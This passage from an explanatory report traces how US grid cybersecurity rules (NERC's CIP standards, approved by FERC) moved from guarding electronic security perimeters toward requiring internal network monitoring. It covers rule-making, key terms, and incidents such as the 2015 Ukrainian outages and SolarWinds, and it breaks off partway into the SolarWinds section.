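# From electronic security perimeters to internal network monitoring in US grid cybersecurity rules

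## How US grid security rules are made, and the terms they use

The bulk electric system is the high-voltage part of the North American grid: large power plants, transmission lines, substations, and the control centers from which operators run them. In the United States, the companies that own and operate it must follow mandatory cybersecurity rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate electricity transmission, approves them and can order new ones.

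For most of their history, the CIP standards required utilities to guard the edge of their control networks but required little monitoring of the traffic inside. In January 2023, FERC ordered monitoring inside that edge. It approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-1, in June 2025, and a wider version, CIP-015-2, in August 2026. Developers of advanced AI now face a similar problem. They need to protect a model's weights, its learned numerical parameters, from intruders already on the company's network, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

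### From statute to standard

Congress created the current system in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code. The section directs FERC to certify a single "Electric Reliability Organization" to write and enforce reliability standards, which every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system must follow. FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006. NERC is not a government agency. It must be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation in its decisions. The 2005 law includes cybersecurity in the scope of the standards but excludes local distribution lines. It also bars NERC and FERC from using a standard to require the construction of new power plants or transmission lines.

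Inside NERC, a standard begins as a written request. A drafting team, mostly people from the industry, turns the request into text, posts it for comment, revises it and puts it to a vote. The voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives each segment equal weight, so that no single interest can defeat a proposal and no two can dominate the process. Approval requires a weighted two-thirds majority, and at least 75 percent of the ballot pool must return a ballot.

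Weighting votes by segment can give a noticeably different result from a head count. One worked example in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) has a pool of 496 voters. The largest segment, with 250 members, casts 200 yes votes and 40 no votes, a yes share of 0.833. A segment of 20 members casts 7 yes votes and 10 no votes, a share of 0.412. NERC adds the shares of the eight segments that cast yes or no votes, which gives 5.491, and divides by eight. The result is 68.6 percent, just above two-thirds. A head count would have given 75 percent, because the largest segment was strongly in favor.

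Although the ten segments nominally have equal weight, a task force reported in NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) that four had never had enough voters to reach full weight, and that the two segments for electricity users were chronically short of members. The companies that must comply with a standard therefore have a large say in its wording.

After the vote and its own board's approval, NERC files the standard with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", and must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves of any part, it cannot fix the wording itself and must send the standard back to NERC.

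FERC can also start the process by ordering NERC, under section 215(d)(5), to submit a new or modified standard that "addresses a specific matter". In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), a July 2026 order, FERC told NERC to file one or more standards by December 31, 2026, on the risks that large computing facilities pose to the grid. Such an order can set the subject, deadline and objectives, but NERC's drafters still write the requirements. FERC can also approve a standard and require changes to it in the same order, as it did in June 2025 when it approved CIP-015-1 and told NERC to widen it.

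The industry might vote down a standard that FERC has ordered, but NERC's board has special authority to finish the standard if that happens. The industry ballot therefore has a strong influence on an ordered standard but is not a final veto. According to NERC, the board went more than a decade without using this authority, then used it twice in 2024, for standards on cold weather and on how certain generators behave during grid disturbances. In February 2026, the board accepted a package of reforms meant to speed up the standards process, as Mitchell reports in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*.

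### What makes a requirement auditable

A CIP standard consists of numbered requirements (R1, R2 and so on). Each has a matching measure (M1, M2), which lists examples of evidence that would satisfy an auditor, such as a written procedure, a firewall configuration or dated logs. NERC also assigns each requirement a violation risk factor, which grades the danger a violation would pose to the grid, and violation severity levels, which grade how far a utility fell short.

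Under Requirement R3 of CIP-015-1, for example, utilities must have a process to protect their monitoring data from unauthorized deletion or modification, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). An auditor can ask to see the process, check who has permission to delete the data, and compare the written rule with the actual settings. The auditor would have nothing comparable to check if the requirement were only to keep intruders out. However, a utility can pass this kind of audit by having the right processes and records, which is weaker evidence of security than a test against a skilled attacker.

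NERC, or a regional body to which it has delegated enforcement, may penalize a utility that violates the requirements, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It then files the penalty with FERC, which can review it. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. Under the U.S. Code, a penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the utility's efforts to fix it. FERC can also investigate and penalize a utility on its own initiative.

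Some control devices stay in service for decades and cannot perform the functions that a modern security rule assumes. Since 2008, utilities have been able to apply for a "technical feasibility exception", which lets them substitute another measure that gives comparable security. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved standards that replace this application process with the phrase "per system capability". Under this wording, a utility decides for itself that a device cannot comply and chooses the substitute. FERC worried that it and NERC would no longer see these decisions, so it ordered NERC to develop clear criteria and mandatory reporting by utilities, and to give FERC an annual summary.

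### A control center and a substation

The CIP standards apply to computers according to the harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. In NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a device is a BES (bulk electric system) Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that matters to reliable operation. Having backup equipment does not exempt the device. Utilities group these devices into BES Cyber Systems, each performing one or more reliability tasks.

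A utility then rates each BES Cyber System as high, medium or low impact, using criteria in the standard CIP-002. The rating determines which controls in the other CIP standards apply (FERC, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System*, 2023).

A hypothetical utility with a control center in a city and a substation forty miles away can illustrate the remaining terms. At the control center, servers collect readings from the grid, and operators at consoles send commands to open or close circuit breakers. The utility rates the servers and consoles as high impact. They share a network that uses a routable protocol, which means messages carry addresses and can pass from one network to another, as they do on the internet.

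The utility draws an *electronic security perimeter* around this network. NERC's long-standing definition is "the logical border surrounding a network" to which BES Cyber Systems connect by a routable protocol. The revision that FERC approved in March 2026 also allows a boundary defined by access points alone. The utility marks the perimeter on a network diagram and enforces it with firewalls. An *electronic access point* is an interface on the perimeter, such as a firewall port, that lets routable traffic in or out.

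The substation has its own network, perimeter and access point. Its network connects relays, which are devices that trip a circuit breaker when they sense a fault. In this example, the relays are medium impact. A communications line joins the two sites, and a server at the control center can exchange routable messages with the relays in both directions. The relays therefore have *external routable connectivity*, meaning that a machine outside their perimeter can reach them over a two-way routable connection. Whether some rules apply depends on this property. CIP-015-1, for example, covers high impact systems with or without it, but medium impact systems only if they have it.

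Other machines matter because of where they sit or what they control:

- A printer on the control center's network performs no reliability task, but an intruder could use it to reach the servers. NERC calls it a *Protected Cyber Asset* and gives it the same rating as the highest-rated system inside the perimeter.
- Firewalls and the servers that check passwords are *electronic access control or monitoring systems* (EACMS). So is the machine that an engineer working from home must log into before reaching the control network, which NERC calls an Intermediate System. Under the older definition, this machine has to stand outside the perimeter.
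- The computer that decides which badges open the control room door, and logs each entry, is a *physical access control system* (PACS). The badge reader on the wall is not.

EACMS and PACS can thus be outside the perimeter even though they help control who gets in. An intruder who takes over the password server may be able to enter the control network as a trusted user.

### Traffic across the edge and traffic inside it

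When an operator sends a command to a relay at the substation, the message crosses two perimeters. It leaves through the control center's access point and enters through the substation's. A firewall at either point can inspect the message and block it.

Much of the traffic does not pass through an access point. Servers exchange data with consoles, and relays exchange data with other relays in the same substation. This is *east-west traffic*, the communication between devices inside a network.

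Suppose an intruder steals a maintenance contractor's password and uses it to log into a console at the control center. The firewall records a permitted login. From the console, the intruder reaches a server, steals an administrator's password there, and uses it to take over a second server. Security specialists call moving from device to device in this way *lateral movement*. All of it is east-west traffic, so a utility that monitors only its access points may have no record of anything after the login.

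*Internal network security monitoring* (INSM) is meant to fill this gap. FERC describes it as network monitoring within a "trust zone", a group of systems with the same level of protection. It has three stages, in which a utility collects traffic from inside the zone, detects activity that departs from the normal pattern, and analyzes what it finds. FERC calls the zone that the grid rules cover the "CIP-networked environment". FERC and NERC later disagreed about whether that zone stops at the electronic security perimeter.

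### Assume breach, zero trust and defense in depth

To *assume breach* is to design defenses as if an intruder were already inside the network. An organization can do this in different ways, such as monitoring internal traffic, dividing its network into smaller parts, encrypting stored data, or rehearsing its recovery from an attack.

*Zero trust* is a more specific idea about how to control access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network "viewed as compromised". Least privilege means each user or program gets only the access its task needs. Per-request means permission to use one resource does not carry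 over to the next.

Assume breach is therefore the premise, and zero trust is one way to act on it. In the US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, zero trust starts from the assumption that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred".

Rose and colleagues compare an implicit trust zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed through one security checkpoint move freely and are all considered trusted. A zero trust design moves the checkpoints as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the zone. Access at each checkpoint depends on who is asking, the condition of their device, and whether the request fits their usual behavior. No user or device is trusted just for being on the company's own network.

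The idea predates the mandatory CIP standards. Rose and colleagues trace it partly to the Jericho Forum, a group that was publicizing the limits of perimeter defenses in 2004, a year before Congress passed section 215. They predict that most organizations will combine the two approaches rather than abandon perimeters. Unlike the CIP standards, their guidance is voluntary for private companies.

*Defense in depth* is the older and broader principle of using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose everything. It is compatible with zero trust but does not require assuming a breach. A utility could put a fence, a locked door, two firewalls and a password check around its control network, and still trust any machine that had passed all of them.

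The intruder at the control center's console now tries to reach a server that the contractor has no reason to use. If all the utility's layers of defense face outward, nothing blocks the connection. If the utility has internal monitoring, the connection still goes through, but the system records it and may alert an analyst, who then has to recognize the problem and respond in time. Under zero trust, a checkpoint in front of the server should refuse the request because the contractor's account doesn't have permission to use the server.

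Under zero trust, an intruder who steals the account of an operator with permission may still make requests that look legitimate. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials and insiders among the threats that remain, which is one reason their model includes continuous monitoring. A utility can monitor every message on its network without adopting zero trust, because monitoring does not change who may connect to what. CIP-015-1 requires this kind of monitoring on the premise that an intruder may already be inside, but it does not require a zero trust architecture.

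## 2003 to 2013: rules built around a guarded perimeter

NERC added the electronic security perimeter to the grid rules in 2003 through a temporary standard. By November 2013, when FERC approved the fifth version of the CIP standards, the perimeter shaped how utilities defended their control networks, what they monitored, and which computers the rules covered. Utilities had to watch traffic that crossed the perimeter and keep logs on the devices inside it, but they did not have to watch traffic between those devices.

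### The temporary standard of 2003

The early worry was that outsiders could reach control equipment directly. *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns*, published in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes a 1997 assessment by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The committee found that anyone on a utility's corporate network could reach some grid controls, that anyone with the right phone number could trip certain circuit breakers, and that some utilities had not changed their remote-access passwords in years.

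On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted internet services for several hours. Two electricity organizations could not control the grid from their primary control centers for hours, although no customers lost power. Noble (2003), who worked for New England's grid operator and chaired the drafting team, cited the incident in *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard* when he asked NERC's voters to pass an emergency standard. He reported that people who had studied the two failures thought the proposed standard would have prevented at least one of them. He expected major attacks to rise from one or two a year to two or more a month. He also warned that if the industry did not act, the federal government or the states might impose their own rules.

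NERC's board adopted Urgent Action Standard 1200 on August 13, 2003, according to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request Form* (2003). The next day, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry made recommendations on computer security that FERC later cited, although a cyberattack had not caused the blackout.

A presentation by the consulting firm KEMA lists the standard's sections, including 1203, "Electronic Security Perimeter", and 1204, "Electronic Access Controls". The standard applied only to control centers. According to a speaker quoted in the trade magazine Control, it left out the distributed control systems that run equipment in power plants and carried no real penalties.

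NERC based its permanent standard on this temporary one. An employee of a Nebraska utility objected that the plan was too prescriptive and asked NERC to start with "a clean slate". In NERC's *Drafting Team responses to comments received during first posting* (2003), the drafters replied that they had learned a lot from the temporary standard and wanted to keep what was useful.

The perimeter was one of the ideas NERC kept. *Draft Version 1 Cyber Security Standard 1300* (2004) defined it as the logical border around "the secure network". A later draft, *Cyber Security Standards CIP 002 009* (2005), defined a cyber security incident as a malicious or suspicious event that compromised a perimeter, disrupted a critical device, or attempted to do either. An intruder already inside the perimeter who moved quietly between machines did not clearly fit either category.

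### From Order No. 706 to version 5

NERC filed eight standards, CIP-002 to CIP-009, in August 2006. FERC made them mandatory in January 2008 by approving them in Order No. 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). Under CIP-002, a utility identified its critical assets, such as control centers, and the "critical cyber assets" they depended on. It then put an electronic perimeter around those computers under CIP-005, put a physical perimeter around the electronic one under CIP-006, and secured the machines inside under CIP-007. The other standards covered management, staff, incident response and recovery.

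FERC approved this structure but told NERC to tighten it. The original text let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" and, for some requirements, document an "acceptance of risk" instead of reducing the risk. FERC ordered NERC to remove both phrases.

The revisions took almost six years. FERC approved version 2 in September 2009 and version 3 in March 2010, but both only partly complied with Order No. 706. Under version 3, each utility still chose its critical assets through its own NERC-mandated risk assessment. Version 4, approved in April 2012, replaced that assessment with 17 fixed criteria. When FERC approved version 4, it also gave NERC until March 31, 2013 to file standards that fully complied with Order No. 706.

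NERC filed version 5 two months before the deadline. FERC approved it on November 22, 2013 in Order No. 791, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), and let utilities skip version 4. Version 5 replaced critical cyber assets with BES Cyber Systems and introduced the high, medium and low impact ratings. Version 3 remained in force during the 24 or 36 months utilities had to comply.

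### How CIP-005 works

The CIP-005 standard sets the rules for the perimeter. Its early wording, reproduced in *CIP-005* by the software vendor TIBCO, begins by requiring every critical cyber asset to be inside a perimeter. In version 5, Requirement R1 applies this to high and medium impact systems that connect to a network by a routable protocol.

After drawing its perimeters, a utility lists every access point. Under version 5, all routable traffic between a protected system and the outside must pass through a listed access point. An unlisted second cable to the corporate network therefore violates the rule, even if no intruder ever uses it.

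At each access point, the utility must deny traffic by default, so the firewall blocks every connection that the utility has not specifically allowed. In the running example, the control center's server may need to send commands to the substation's relays in DNP3, a widely used protocol for utility control messages. DNP3 normally uses port 20000 (a port is a numbered channel on which a program receives messages). The utility would allow that server to reach those relays on that port and block all other traffic.

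Version 1 already required denying access by default and keeping a record of open ports. Version 5 also requires a reason for each permission, so an auditor can go through the firewall's rules one by one and ask why each exists. It explicitly covers outbound as well as inbound traffic, which matters because malicious software often contacts its operator from inside the network to receive instructions.

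Under version 1, utilities had to monitor and log access at the access points at all times. If a system could not raise automatic alerts, they had to review the logs at least every 90 days. FERC thought 90 days was too long and said weekly review was generally appropriate.

Several companies and regional bodies objected that a control center's firewalls could record several million events a day, too many for a person to read. FERC agreed that utilities could review samples or filtered logs, but still wanted some human review because an automated system may miss an attack that its designers did not foresee. FERC let NERC decide how often the reviews should occur. Version 5 moved the logging duty to CIP-007, which requires a review at least every 15 days for high impact systems.

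The rules for remote users changed the most. Version 1 required, where technically feasible, "strong procedural and technical controls" to verify who was connecting. FERC asked for clearer examples, such as digital certificates or two-factor authentication. Entergy, a utility, argued that good passwords were enough if the equipment dropped a call after three wrong attempts.

Under Requirement R2 of CIP-005-5, the version 5 text, a remote user must connect through an Intermediate System, so that the user's own computer never connects directly to a protected device. The connection must be encrypted as far as the Intermediate System, and the user must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a physical token.

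According to FERC, NERC described version 5 as focusing on individual access points, whereas earlier versions had focused on the perimeter as a whole. This made the checks at each access point more specific, but the devices still had to sit within a defined perimeter.

### The second defensive measure

In Order No. 706, FERC called the perimeter "a first line of defense" and warned that any single measure depends on the people who maintain it. It therefore ordered NERC to require defense in depth, with at least two distinct security measures for each perimeter in case one failed.

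Many in the industry had objected when FERC proposed extra layers of security in July 2007. NERC accepted that they made sense in control centers but questioned their value in substations and power plants. Each additional device delayed messages, took up space and needed maintenance. Suppliers might not have certified equipment for every control protocol. NERC also argued that a chain of devices is less reliable than a single one. If traffic must pass through two devices that each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the path works about 99.8 percent of the time, and expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5.

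FERC answered that utilities can often configure security devices to let traffic through when they fail, so adding one need not reduce availability. Manitoba, a Canadian utility, argued that one monitored electronic barrier was enough when combined with physical security. FERC rejected this, saying that "a single electronic device is too easy to bypass". It did allow exceptions where a second measure was technically infeasible, and it did not specify what that measure should be.

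Some commenters wanted more protection inside the perimeter. The ISA99 Team, a group connected with industrial control security standards, argued that utilities should segment their control networks to protect old devices that could not protect themselves. Segmentation would have put barriers in an intruder's way after the first breach. FERC left the choice of measures to NERC's drafters.

Requirement R1.5 of CIP-005-5 also requires utilities to have a method for detecting "known or suspected malicious communications", both inbound and outbound, at their access points. An intrusion detection system can do this by comparing messages with the patterns of known attacks. It can detect malicious messages that a basic firewall would permit because their addresses and ports are allowed.

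R1.5 applies to the access points of all high impact systems, but to those of medium impact systems only at control centers. NERC had made a similar distinction between control centers and substations when it objected to FERC's 2007 proposal. In the running example, the control center needs both a firewall and malicious traffic detection, while the substation with medium impact relays needs only the firewall.

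A second layer at the entrance helps if the first fails or is misconfigured, but neither examines traffic that never passes through the entrance.

### Where monitoring stopped

Version 5 did require some monitoring inside the perimeter, but it was monitoring of devices. The main duties were:

| Requirement | What the utility monitors | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005-5 R1.5 | Malicious communications through access points | High impact; medium impact at control centers |
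| CIP-007-5 R3 | Malicious code on systems, with methods to deter, detect or prevent it | High and medium impact |
| CIP-007-5 R4.1 | Logins, failed access attempts and detected malicious code, as far as the system can log them | High and medium impact |
| CIP-010-1 R2 | Unauthorized changes to a system's configuration | High impact |

Utilities following these rules could detect an intruder who made mistakes. Antivirus software might recognize the intruder's tools, or a server might record a series of failed logins. But the rules did not require utilities to collect the messages between devices inside a perimeter, learn what normal traffic looked like, or investigate new connections.

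An intruder could take over a maintenance contractor's laptop and wait for the contractor to log in through the Intermediate System. Once the contractor has supplied both proofs of identity, the intruder could use the open session to reach a console at the control center. Detection tools at the access point may register only a permitted remote session. From the console, the intruder could then log into a server with an administrator's stolen password.

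The server records a successful login. Under CIP-007-5, the utility must generate alerts for detected malicious code and for failures of the logging system, plus any other events it chooses. A login with a valid password does not have to trigger an alert. Because the control center is high impact, someone must review a summary or sample of the logs within 15 days, but that person may not notice a single login that looks legitimate. The medium impact substation has no fixed deadline for reviewing logs, and some older relays there may be unable to record logins.

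In Order No. 706, FERC warned that an attacker could enter a critical system during a 90-day gap between log reviews and extend that access "throughout the enterprise" without the company knowing. Its remedy was to review logs more often. FERC also noted that log review related to a network monitoring recommendation from the 2003 blackout inquiry, but it did not order utilities to monitor internal traffic.

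FERC's principle of "mutual distrust" had the same limit. FERC wanted utilities to distrust any communication that crossed a perimeter, even one from a neighboring utility or the regional grid operator. One utility, Northern Indiana, feared it would have to cut its link to the regional operator. FERC explained that the principle meant "appropriate skepticism", not a refusal to communicate. As in zero trust, a message's origin did not make it trustworthy. But FERC applied the principle only to messages crossing the perimeter, so utilities could still trust traffic between a console and a server inside it.

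At least one company, Juniper, proposed monitoring the control network itself. It said that where utilities could not apply security patches, they should have to install intrusion detection or prevention systems that could interpret control protocols. Juniper sells network security equipment, so it had a commercial interest. FERC did not adopt the proposal. Utilities that could not patch a device had to justify an exception and reduce the risk in some other way.

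When FERC approved version 5 in 2013, it ordered changes in four areas: vague compliance language, low impact systems, portable devices and communication networks. None of them required monitoring of traffic inside a perimeter, an omission that FERC called a gap in 2023.

### The perimeter decides what the rules cover

The perimeter also determined which devices fell under the rules. The wording in TIBCO's *CIP-005* shows that the early CIP-005 required protection even for noncritical devices inside a perimeter. A printer on the control center's network therefore fell under the rules, while a similar printer on the office network next door did not.

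For each device inside an electronic perimeter, the utility had to put the device within a physical perimeter, manage its security patches, protect it from malicious software, log security events and assess its vulnerabilities every year. Consumers, a Michigan utility, asked FERC to require antivirus software only on systems vulnerable to viruses, and to favor protection at the perimeter. FERC refused, saying that all devices inside a perimeter needed protection, whatever operating system they used.

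This gave utilities an incentive to keep their perimeters small. A utility could reduce its compliance work by moving printers and office computers to another network, which would also improve security by removing some of the machines an intruder might use. However, a device moved outside the perimeter could fall outside the rules while still having some influence over the control network.

The rules partly addressed this by covering EACMS, such as firewalls and password servers, even outside the perimeter. Otherwise, a utility could have left them unprotected by drawing the perimeter to exclude them. These systems had to meet only a specified set of the requirements.

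The early CIP-005 also excluded communication links between two perimeters, though it treated the endpoints of those links as access points. In the example, the standard covered the equipment at each end of the line from the control center to the substation, but not the forty miles of line between them. NERC's *Relevant CIP Reliabilty Standards*, the version 4 text, kept an exemption for these links. In 2013, FERC told NERC to define communication networks and develop standards to protect them.

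The first four versions also broadly exempted equipment that communicated by non-routable protocols, for example over a serial connection between two devices. Version 5 removed this exemption, so a relay connected only by a serial line could count as part of a BES Cyber System. Many requirements, including those for an electronic perimeter, still depended on whether equipment had a routable connection.

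Under version 5, a laptop or USB drive connected for 30 days or less for maintenance or similar work did not count as a BES Cyber Asset, even though it could carry malware past firewalls. FERC accepted that applying the full rules to every portable device would be too burdensome, but it ordered NERC to write separate protections for these devices.

### Why the design made sense at the time

A perimeter was a reasonable answer to the weaknesses investigators found in 1997. Intruders could come in through corporate networks, phone lines and neglected remote connections. A utility could list those connections, close the ones it did not need and put controls on the rest. If a substation had one routable link to the outside, a well-managed firewall could block many attacks before they reached a relay.

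The age of the equipment was another reason to put protection at the edge, where a firewall could protect devices without changing their software. Entergy told FERC that most field equipment used for remote access could not be upgraded to support two-factor authentication. Consumers pointed out that some critical devices could not run antivirus software. MidAmerican, another utility, warned that vendors had tuned and certified control systems for specific communication speeds, so extra security layers could cause harmful delays.

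These companies would have had to pay for stricter rules, so they had reason to emphasize the difficulties. FERC rejected several of their arguments and suggested that newer equipment was fast enough to handle extra security layers, but it took the risk of disruption more seriously. It had proposed that utilities test their live perimeters for weaknesses at least once every three years. NERC replied that a badly run test could interrupt operations, and FERC agreed to let utilities test a representative copy of the system instead.

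Passive monitoring copies traffic without sending test messages, so it would have carried less risk of disruption than a live attack test. It would still have required equipment, storage and people who could interpret the results. Some utilities told FERC that they lacked the technology to review even their existing access logs efficiently. These limits made internal monitoring harder to require in 2008, although a focus on the perimeter may also have delayed it.

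A perimeter was also easy to inspect. The early measures for CIP-005, reproduced in TIBCO's *CIP-005*, required access logs and documentation of the perimeter, its access controls and the annual vulnerability assessment. An auditor could check the network diagram against the cables and the written permissions against the firewall's settings.

In version 5, NERC proposed that utilities "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies in carrying out 17 requirements, because it wanted to move away from treating every small lapse as a violation. FERC supported that aim but found the wording too vague to enforce. It had warned earlier that a utility might postpone its self-assessment until just before an audit, and that auditors might not know whether a problem the utility was already correcting still counted as a violation. FERC ordered NERC to remove the language or propose a clearer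 alternative.

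## 2015 to 2021: intrusions that got past the perimeter

On December 23, 2015, attackers who had logged in with valid credentials remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies, cutting power to more than 225,000 customers. In December 2020, investigators were tracing a tampered software update that had reached about 18,000 organizations, including some US electric utilities. Both intrusions used forms of access that a firewall would normally allow. US rule-makers responded mainly by adding checks on what came into a utility's network, and left the detection of intruders already inside to voluntary programs.

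### The Ukrainian outages

ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, based its account of the 2015 attack on interviews with company staff. It reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that the attackers operated the breakers using "legitimate credentials obtained via unknown means". They connected through virtual private networks, the encrypted links that let staff work from outside, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine power outages caused by cyberattacks affected 225,000 customers, says US*. They then used either general remote administration tools or the control system's own software to send the breakers the kind of command an operator might send during normal work.

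The attackers hit three Ukrainian power companies within 30 minutes. An early count found 80,000 affected customers, but the total later rose to about 225,000, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the security training organization SANS and E-ISAC, NERC's information-sharing center for the electricity industry. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power after several hours.

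The attackers had begun exploring the companies' systems about six months earlier, and nobody had noticed, according to the law firm Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. By December the attackers understood the control networks well. The companies therefore had months to find them before any customer lost power. Internal monitoring might still have missed them, since someone would have had to tell their activity apart from normal work.

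The attack also partly supported the case for a better perimeter, because under version 5's rules for remote users, a stolen password alone should not be enough to get in. But the victims were distribution companies, and Congress had excluded local distribution from the US standards, so a similar American company might have had no CIP obligations for the systems the attackers used.

A second attack followed in December 2016, and E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used in the December 2016 Ukrainian Power* (2017) examined the software behind it. In January 2019, the Director of National Intelligence told a Senate committee that Russia could cause similar disruption in the United States, such as cutting off a distribution network for at least a few hours. In the same assessment, which FERC later quoted in *Potential Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability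 Standards* (2020), the Director warned that "Moscow is mapping our critical infrastructure" so that it could cause substantial damage later. The US government's official alert on the 2015 attack did not attribute it to Russian state actors until July 2021, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the finding to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

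E-ISAC and SANS offered defenders several ideas for reducing the risk of a similar attack. Utilities were free to ignore them.

### A standard for suppliers

In July 2016, seven months after the first Ukrainian outage, FERC issued Order No. 829, directing NERC to write a standard on the risks of buying control system hardware, software and services from outside suppliers. Utilities deliberately install these products inside the perimeter, so a utility that blocks every unknown connection may still put a vendor's compromised program on its most important server.

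NERC wrote three standards in response to FERC's order. FERC approved them and gave utilities eighteen months to comply (Inside Privacy, *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management*). The main one, CIP-013, became enforceable in October 2020 (Industrial Cyber, *Dragos warns that power utilities may be affected by SolarWinds breach*), more than four years after the order.

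CIP-013 works through purchasing. In new contracts, utilities had to address issues such as how a vendor would notify them of security incidents and how its staff would connect remotely. FERC noted that the standard also partly covered integrity checks on software and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. If a utility buys an update for its relays, for example, the check can show that the file it received is the one the vendor released.

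These controls moved screening earlier, from the access point to the purchase, but the utility was still screening what came in. It did not have to monitor how a product behaved on the network after installation.

The standard also left out low impact systems. NERC surveyed the industry and reported in December 2019 that more than half of low impact power generation sites allowed third parties electronic access. It concluded that a coordinated attack on many such sites could affect the grid well beyond the local area. NERC's staff recommended extending the supply-chain standards to low impact systems with remote access. In February 2020, NERC's board chose a narrower project to add policies on malicious communications and vendor remote access to another standard, CIP-003.

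### FERC's comparison with the NIST framework

FERC moved closer to considering internal monitoring in June 2020, when it issued a notice of inquiry, a formal request for comment that comes before any proposed rule. Its staff had compared the CIP standards with NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework*, a guide to managing cyber risk. The framework has five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), divided into 23 categories and 108 subcategories. The US Government Accountability Office had sent Congress a similar comparison in August 2019.

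FERC's staff looked for topics in the framework that the CIP standards might not adequately cover. They set aside any that fell outside the standards' scope, such as general corporate governance, and asked whether the remaining gaps posed a significant risk to the grid. This left three categories: data security, the detection of "anomalies and events", and the mitigation of incidents.

The detection category has five subcategories. An organization should:

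- establish a baseline of its network operations and expected data flows
- analyze detected events to understand the attacker's targets and methods
- combine event data from multiple sources
- determine the impact of events
- set thresholds for alerts

A baseline of normal network traffic comes closest to internal monitoring. If a utility knows that a control center server normally exchanges data with six consoles and a substation, a new connection from that server to the password server stands out.

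However, FERC's detailed questions covered only the second and fourth items, and only for low impact systems. Both items concern what a utility does after it has detected something, and FERC did not ask specifically about baselines. Utilities with medium and high impact systems already had to "identify, classify, and respond to" cyber security incidents under CIP-008, which FERC thought corresponded to those two items. In a final question, FERC invited comments on any other part of the detection category, for systems of any impact rating, so commenters could have raised internal monitoring there.

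The framework's detect function also has a separate category called "security continuous monitoring", which the staff did not list among the three possible gaps. They may have thought that the existing standards covered it well enough, or that any shortfall posed too little risk to list. Less than two years later, in January 2022, FERC called the lack of internal network monitoring a gap in the standards.

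FERC warned that someone who compromised a low impact system, which is less protected, could use it as "a launching point" to reach medium and high impact systems. It did not discuss an intruder moving between two devices inside the same well-protected perimeter.

The rest of the inquiry dealt with coordinated attacks. Planners generally design the grid to survive the loss of its largest single component, but an attacker can strike many places at once. The risk may have grown as smaller, scattered generators replaced large central plants, because many of the smaller ones are classed as low impact and do not have to meet the full set of CIP standards.

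FERC's main US example was an incident that NERC had described in September 2019. An attacker used a known flaw in the web interface of a vendor's firewall to make the devices reboot, without needing to log in. The reboots cut communications between a low impact control center and several generation sites for less than five minutes at a time, but did not disturb the grid. FERC thought the incident might have been the first coordinated cyberattack on the US bulk-power system. It showed that a perimeter device could itself become a target, though FERC did not report that the attacker had entered a control network.

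### The industry's answers

FERC received 24 comments, which it summarized five years later in *Potential Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2025). Most commenters, including NERC, two electricity trade associations and a council of regional grid operators, said the CIP standards adequately covered the three categories. They counted the standards in force, those awaiting implementation and those NERC was still writing.

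Others accepted that the standards might not address some parts of the framework but objected to the comparison because they thought the two served fundamentally different purposes. The objection had some merit, because an organization can adapt the framework to its own business, while a utility can face a penalty for violating a CIP requirement. Sensible general guidance therefore does not automatically make a good enforceable rule. But the objection did not settle whether a utility could detect an intruder on its control network. New Jersey's utility regulator supported using the framework as a reference.

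A few commenters, including Jonathan Appelbaum, who commented as an individual, and Forescout, a network security company, suggested more protection for low impact systems. Forescout had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the utilities had an interest in avoiding new compliance costs.

NERC said it could reduce the risk of coordinated attacks through studies, alerts, information sharing, training exercises and work with the industry on priorities, none of which would have created a new requirement.

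Comments were due within 90 days of the notice's publication, so the comment period closed before the SolarWinds compromise became public. By then, the attackers had been active for months.

### SolarWinds and the trusted update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets organizations monitor their computer networks. CISA's alert on the wider campaign, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, dates the compromises to at least March 2020. In April 2021, the US government attributed them to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

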